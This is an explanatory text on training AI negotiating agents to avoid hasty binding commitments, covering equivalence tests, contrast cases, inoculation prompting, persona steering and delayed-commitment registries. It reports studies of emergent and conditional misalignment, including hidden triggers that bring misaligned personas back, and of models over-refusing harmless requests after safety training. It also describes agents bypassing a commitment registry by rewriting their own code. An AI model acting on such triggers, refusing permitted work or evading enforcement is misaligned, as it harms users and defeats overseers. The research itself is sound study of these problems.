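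An *equivalence test* is used to check whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure, two one-sided tests. The tester chooses a margin, such as 5 points, then tests whether the change is above −5 and whether it is below +5. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the two models count as equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

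With 1,000 trials per model and promise-keeping rates of 90% and 89%, the 90% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 1.3, so the models pass. If both models really keep 90% of their promises, they have an 80% chance of passing with about 620 trials each. The 200 trials that can detect a 10-point fall are far too few to rule out a 5-point fall.

A result can also be inconclusive, showing neither a significant difference nor equivalence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a sycophancy benchmark, labels such results "unresolved". It confirmed that one effect was absent to within 4.5 points, but left another unresolved because it had too few questions to narrow the range below 15.2 points. With very large samples, both tests can succeed. At 10,000 trials per model, a fall from 90% to 89% is statistically significant and well within a 5-point margin.

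The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, so the tester should choose the margin before seeing the data, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) recommends. For example, Sadab and colleagues tested whether pleading for one person rather than a group changed how much the people holding the money gave. The two appeals were equivalent within a margin of 0.2 standard deviations but not within 0.15.

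The margin for promise-keeping should reflect what people stand to lose. For the partner in the reliance example who loses 90 from a broken promise, a fall in promise-keeping from 95% to 90% eliminates the whole value of relying on the agent, so a 5-point margin would be far too large.

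## Training choices that limit the side effects

Examples of restraint teach a model when to hold back but not when to stop. Trainers can also include contrasting examples where holding back would be a mistake.

### Contrast cases

All four examples below come from the same talks over the reservoir, and only the first calls for restraint.

| Situation | Response to train | Guards against |
|---|---|---|
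| The neighbouring town offers a 55 to 45 split, enforced by a controller that nobody can reprogram for ten years. The offer lapses in an hour, and the drought forecast is due on Wednesday. | "I won't install the controller before I've seen the forecast. We can share the water 55 to 45 in the meantime, and I'll give you an answer on Thursday." | Early commitment (the restraint example) |
| On Thursday the neighbouring town renews its offer. The agent has checked the forecast, and the terms still suit its town. | "The forecast supports this split, so we accept. I've authorised the controller." | Passivity |
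| The neighbouring town demands 70% of the water and calls this final. | "No. Thirty per cent wouldn't cover our households in a dry month. We can offer you 55%, and I'll look at any figures that show you need more." | Exploitability |
| On Monday the agent promised the other town's engineer its pump readings by Thursday. On Wednesday a slightly more valuable task arrives, and there is time for only one. | "Here are the pump readings I promised you." | Weakened promise-keeping |

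In the Thursday case, the agent makes the commitment it had postponed. The firm refusal rules out an agent that merely avoids confrontation, which the signed contracts in the Bayesian example could not do. No single case guards against a change in how the agent sees itself, but in all four it avoids describing itself as an agent that doesn't make commitments.

Contrast cases seem to work much better when they closely match the examples they are meant to limit. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents. A Llama 3 model trained only on refusals also refused every harmless version of these requests, such as a request for a legal way to get documents out of a filing cabinet.

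The team then mixed in harmless requests with helpful answers. With about 22,000 general examples, the model still refused an average of 90% of the requests in five harmless benchmarks, including 96% of school maths problems. With just 248 examples, made by rewriting the harmful training requests to be harmless, the average fell to 29%, and the model refused only 1% of the maths problems. That average was still well above the 7% measured before safety training, and harmful requests succeeded 4.4% of the time instead of 0.5%. In training agents against early commitments, a few hundred examples from the same negotiations may limit side effects more than thousands of ordinary chats.

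The model may learn whatever surface feature separates the restraint examples from the contrast cases. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model answered general questions normally, but when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Similarly, if the restraint examples were all about water and the contrast cases all about flights, an agent might become hesitant about anything involving water. Each subject should therefore appear in both groups, and responses in the two groups should be about equally long.

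Trainers can also select extra examples automatically. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compared several ways to prevent broad misalignment during fine-tuning. The best overall was mixing in 5% ordinary questions and answers, selected because deliberately misaligned models assigned the answers a much lower probability than an aligned model did. To use this method when training for restraint, trainers could deliberately produce a model that stalls or gives in, then choose ordinary examples to which it assigns a low probability.

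### Training on the model's own responses

Training an agent on responses written by people or by another model can also teach it their author's habits. In *on-policy* training, the agent learns from responses it generated itself. Trainers could instruct it to deliberate before making a commitment, collect its answers, keep the good ones and then train it on them without the instruction. These answers are already fairly likely under the model, so learning them should change it less than learning someone else's would. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* did something similar in one version of its fine-tuning, which trained GPT-3.5 on its own answers.

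*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that on-policy methods, which train a model on its own responses, make it forget less of what it could do before. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that ordinary fine-tuning also causes far less forgetting if developers choose the settings for what the model retains as well as for what it learns. Training for the last gains on the new task can cause severe forgetting, even with on-policy methods. Developers might therefore do better to accept an agent that occasionally commits too early than to train until it never does.

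Training models on their own responses (on-policy training) also reduced misalignment in some of them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When given unrelated questions with the same prompt, the model trained on its own responses gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the one trained on another model's responses. On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Keeping the written reasoning in the training data cut DeepSeek's rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. This favors including the agent's reasons for waiting in restraint examples.

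However, a model's own responses contain its existing faults. If it concedes too readily, its examples of restraint will include overly generous counter-offers, and training on them would strengthen the habit unless someone filters them out.

### Inoculation prompting

In *inoculation prompting*, trainers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it when the model is used. Two teams published the method in 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its language in general. When they trained a model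 on insecure code, telling it during training that it was malicious greatly reduced emergent misalignment (harmful behaviour beyond the coding task), although the model still learned to write insecure code.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the method against sycophancy. They trained a small model on maths conversations in which the user was always right, which also taught it to agree with users who were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this effect, but the instruction was much less effective when it began with "Respond" instead of "Behave". Trainers can choose between instructions by testing how strongly each one brings out the trait before training, since the strongest usually worked best. But they must know in advance which trait to prevent, and preliminary results suggest that the protection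 may weaken with longer training.

For restraint, the added instruction might be "You put off every decision for as long as you can." But that instruction also explains the behaviour the trainers want. Spanish and capitals are separate features of an answer, while declining the controller postpones both a decision and a lock-in. A model told to put off everything might therefore learn no restraint at all.

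Later tests showed that the unwanted trait can return. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) measured a misalignment rate of 1.2% in inoculated Qwen models with no system prompt, and 48.1% when they restored the inoculation prompt. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning can trigger the trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that made it identify as Hitler, inoculating it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The persona often came back when they told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. By analogy, a user who tells an inoculated agent "Don't put this off" might make it stall.

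Kwon and colleagues could partly predict which prompts would trigger misalignment by comparing the model's activations just before it answers with its activations on the inoculated training examples. In the smaller of their two models, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the misalignment rate, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts. Trainers could use this comparison to look for risky prompts before release.

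Attempts to remove the trigger are recent. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation to an earlier stage of training, but a prompt mentioning quarantine still raised misalignment from 21% to 51% on questions close to the training data. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds a stage that trains the model to respond to the inoculation prompt as it would without it. Inoculation can still be worthwhile even if a trigger remains. Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in realistic reinforcement learning.

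### Steering during training

A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. To find one for timidity, researchers would have the model answer the same questions under a prompt that asks for timid answers and a prompt that asks for confident ones, then subtract the average activations of the second set from those of the first. In *preventive steering*, they add a multiple of this vector while the model trains:

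steered activation = activation + *α* × persona vector

where *α* sets the strength. The vector already supplies the timidity, so training has less reason to build it into the parameters. The trainers remove the vector afterwards.

Kaczér and colleagues tested this with an "evil" vector on a small Qwen model. The table shows their results averaged over four harmful datasets. The last column shows how much of the trained behaviour remained. If the trained behaviour were restraint, trainers would want to keep it.

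| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the training subject |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Selected ordinary examples (5%) | 1.0% | 36.3% |

Preventive steering almost eliminated broad misalignment, but it also removed more than a third of the narrow behaviour. Steering with a timidity vector could likewise remove some of the restraint, particularly if timidity and patience have similar directions, which trainers could check beforehand. Steering also failed badly in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a smaller model's accuracy on maths problems from 66% to 91%, but training with the evil vector at full strength lowered it to 38%.

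Steering can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to affect. In Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, a vector for hallucination affected refusals more than hallucination. In one Qwen model, it cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72% to 4%, while the hallucination score remained at 77%. This side effect was an improvement, and it may partly have offset damage from the fine-tuning data. A sycophancy vector improved some safety benchmarks and worsened others, and the models remained partly sycophantic. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who tested only capability would have missed these side effects.

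### Repair with benign examples

If side effects appear anyway, more fine-tuning may reverse them. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, using 35 steps of four examples each. Training on secure code reduced its misalignment score from 17.7% to 0.1%, and training on good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Some other bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to normal after 180 steps, and the researchers warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to fix.

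The choice of repair data affects how much restraint a model keeps. The model repaired with secure code wrote less insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original subject reverses what the model learned there, while data from another subject mainly stops the behavior from spreading to other subjects. Trainers who want to keep the restraint should therefore start with examples of booking flights and making promises to colleagues, since examples of signing contracts might undo it.

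A repaired model can still misbehave in situations that resemble the original training. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model like Wang's on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Its misalignment almost vanished on ordinary questions, but was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%, when they asked for answers in a code template. They also cite an Anthropic result that is more worrying for agents, in which safety training on chat-like prompts left up to 70% of the misalignment in place on some agentic tests. A developer who repairs stalling with chat examples should therefore test the agent in actual negotiations. Caution may also be harder to remove than malice, since it largely survived helpfulness training in Plaut's experiments.

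### Knowledge and reasoning instead of disposition

A lighter approach is to give the agent relevant information while it works. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which warned about the side effects of broader interventions, plans to test whether models behave better when their context includes material on safe Pareto improvements. It also hopes to write a checklist of simple risk factors for bad lock-ins. A negotiating agent could use such a checklist to consider whether either side can undo the deal, what it would learn by waiting, and whether signing rules out a better arrangement later. An agent booking flights wouldn't be given the checklist, so its behaviour wouldn't be affected.

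Information alone may not be enough, since the Center has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these mechanisms, even with a lot of context. Prompts also have side effects. The three-step method for surrogate goals avoided them by keeping the explanation out of the conversation in which the model decides.

Developers could also correct specific mistakes, such as rejecting a safe Pareto improvement because the agent misunderstands the other side's incentives, or treating a disputed question as settled. Experts can check the answers in these cases, and training on correct answers should resemble the training of the correct-advice controls, which did not become broadly misaligned. But the Center expects clear failures of this kind in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and it doesn't know how well findings from current models will apply to later ones.

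### Commitments that bind only after a delay

Institutions could also make hasty commitments less dangerous without changing the agents at all. Under one protocol, agents would register their commitments with a shared body, perhaps a blockchain or an international organisation. It would record when each commitment arrived and enforce it only after a fixed delay. With a delay of 24 hours, the dispute over the 60% demands might go like this:

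1. At 9:00, the first AI registers a demand for 60%. A minute later, before seeing this, the second AI registers the same demand.
2. Both demands stay tentative until the next morning, and either AI can still withdraw its own.
3. Before the delay ends, each AI submits a sealed decision that nobody else can read. Only the AI that registered later may make its decision depend on the other's. The first AI decides to keep its demand, and the second decides to withdraw if the first does not.
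4. The registry opens the decisions. The first demand becomes binding, the second lapses, and the second AI takes the remaining 40%.

Because the AIs never fight, each averages 50 if both are equally likely to register first, compared with 48 in the unregulated race. The delay also gives them time to look for a better deal. If the second AI finds one that benefits both, the rules can let the first make its withdrawal conditional on that offer.

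The decision must stay sealed because if the first AI could prove at 9:01 that it would never withdraw, its demand would in effect already be binding. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a sealed decision early cancel the commitment. It also forbids agents from shortening their own delay, because they would otherwise race to do so.

Under this protocol, the AIs would still race to register first. A faster AI would get 60% every time, so both have reason to spend money on speed and to register demands before thinking about them. Agents might also race to seal their decisions, because sealing a decision right away suggests that the agent won't back down. The registry could prevent this by refusing sealed decisions until late in the delay. In bargaining, whoever makes the last offer before the deadline is issuing an ultimatum, so offers need an earlier cut-off.

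Enforcement is harder. An agent could announce its decision and pay a trusted intermediary to seal that exact decision, or build a reputation for ruthlessness by keeping its demand whatever happens. It could also bypass the registry by rewriting its own code. Other agents would have to penalise commitments made outside the registry, at some loss to themselves, and an agent that already has an advantage has little reason to join.

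### How far restraint should spread

Nobody can write training examples for every future commitment race. An agent trained on examples about reservoirs and suppliers may one day have to decide whether to give a successor fixed instructions in a dispute between governments. Restraint is useful only if it carries over to cases like this, but many of the methods above work by stopping what a model learns from carrying over. Kaczér and colleagues found that their selected examples fully preserved the trained behaviour, but they measured this on new questions in the same subject, and restraint would have to carry over to different subjects.

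This is the main reason to teach a broad trait such as good judgement about when to make binding commitments. An agent with that trait would recognise a lock-in labelled as a "maintenance upgrade" in its contract. It would also sign when it had nothing to gain by waiting, and keep its promises, so it would be good if the trait spread. Soligo and colleagues' experiments with bad medical advice suggest that a broad trait may survive later changes to the model better than a narrow one.

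Rules can also fail in situations that developers didn't foresee. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of developers who forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. This is a sensible safeguard, but if a war had left no humans to ask, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal that might prevent further harm.

On the other hand, trainers can't directly check that they have taught good judgement. The same examples may teach timidity instead, which would harm the agent's work everywhere. A narrow rule, such as "get approval before making any commitment that you can't reverse within a year", is easy to test, and its mistakes are limited to the decisions it covers. Users and counterparts can also predict what the agent will do, though a hostile counterpart can design an offer that falls just outside the rule.

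Whether to train an agent for broad restraint or give it a narrow rule depends on what the agent does. Suppose one decision in 100,000 involves a dangerous lock-in, and that broad restraint prevents 80% of these but spoils 2% of ordinary decisions, while a narrow rule prevents 20% and spoils 0.1%. Per 100,000 decisions, broad restraint then prevents 0.6 more lock-ins than the rule and spoils 1,900 more ordinary decisions. It is the better choice only if a dangerous lock-in is at least about 3,200 times as bad as a spoiled ordinary decision. That could easily be true for an agent that negotiates between governments, but it is very unlikely for one that books flights. A developer could train the negotiating agent for broad restraint and give the booking agent only a rule about what it may sign.
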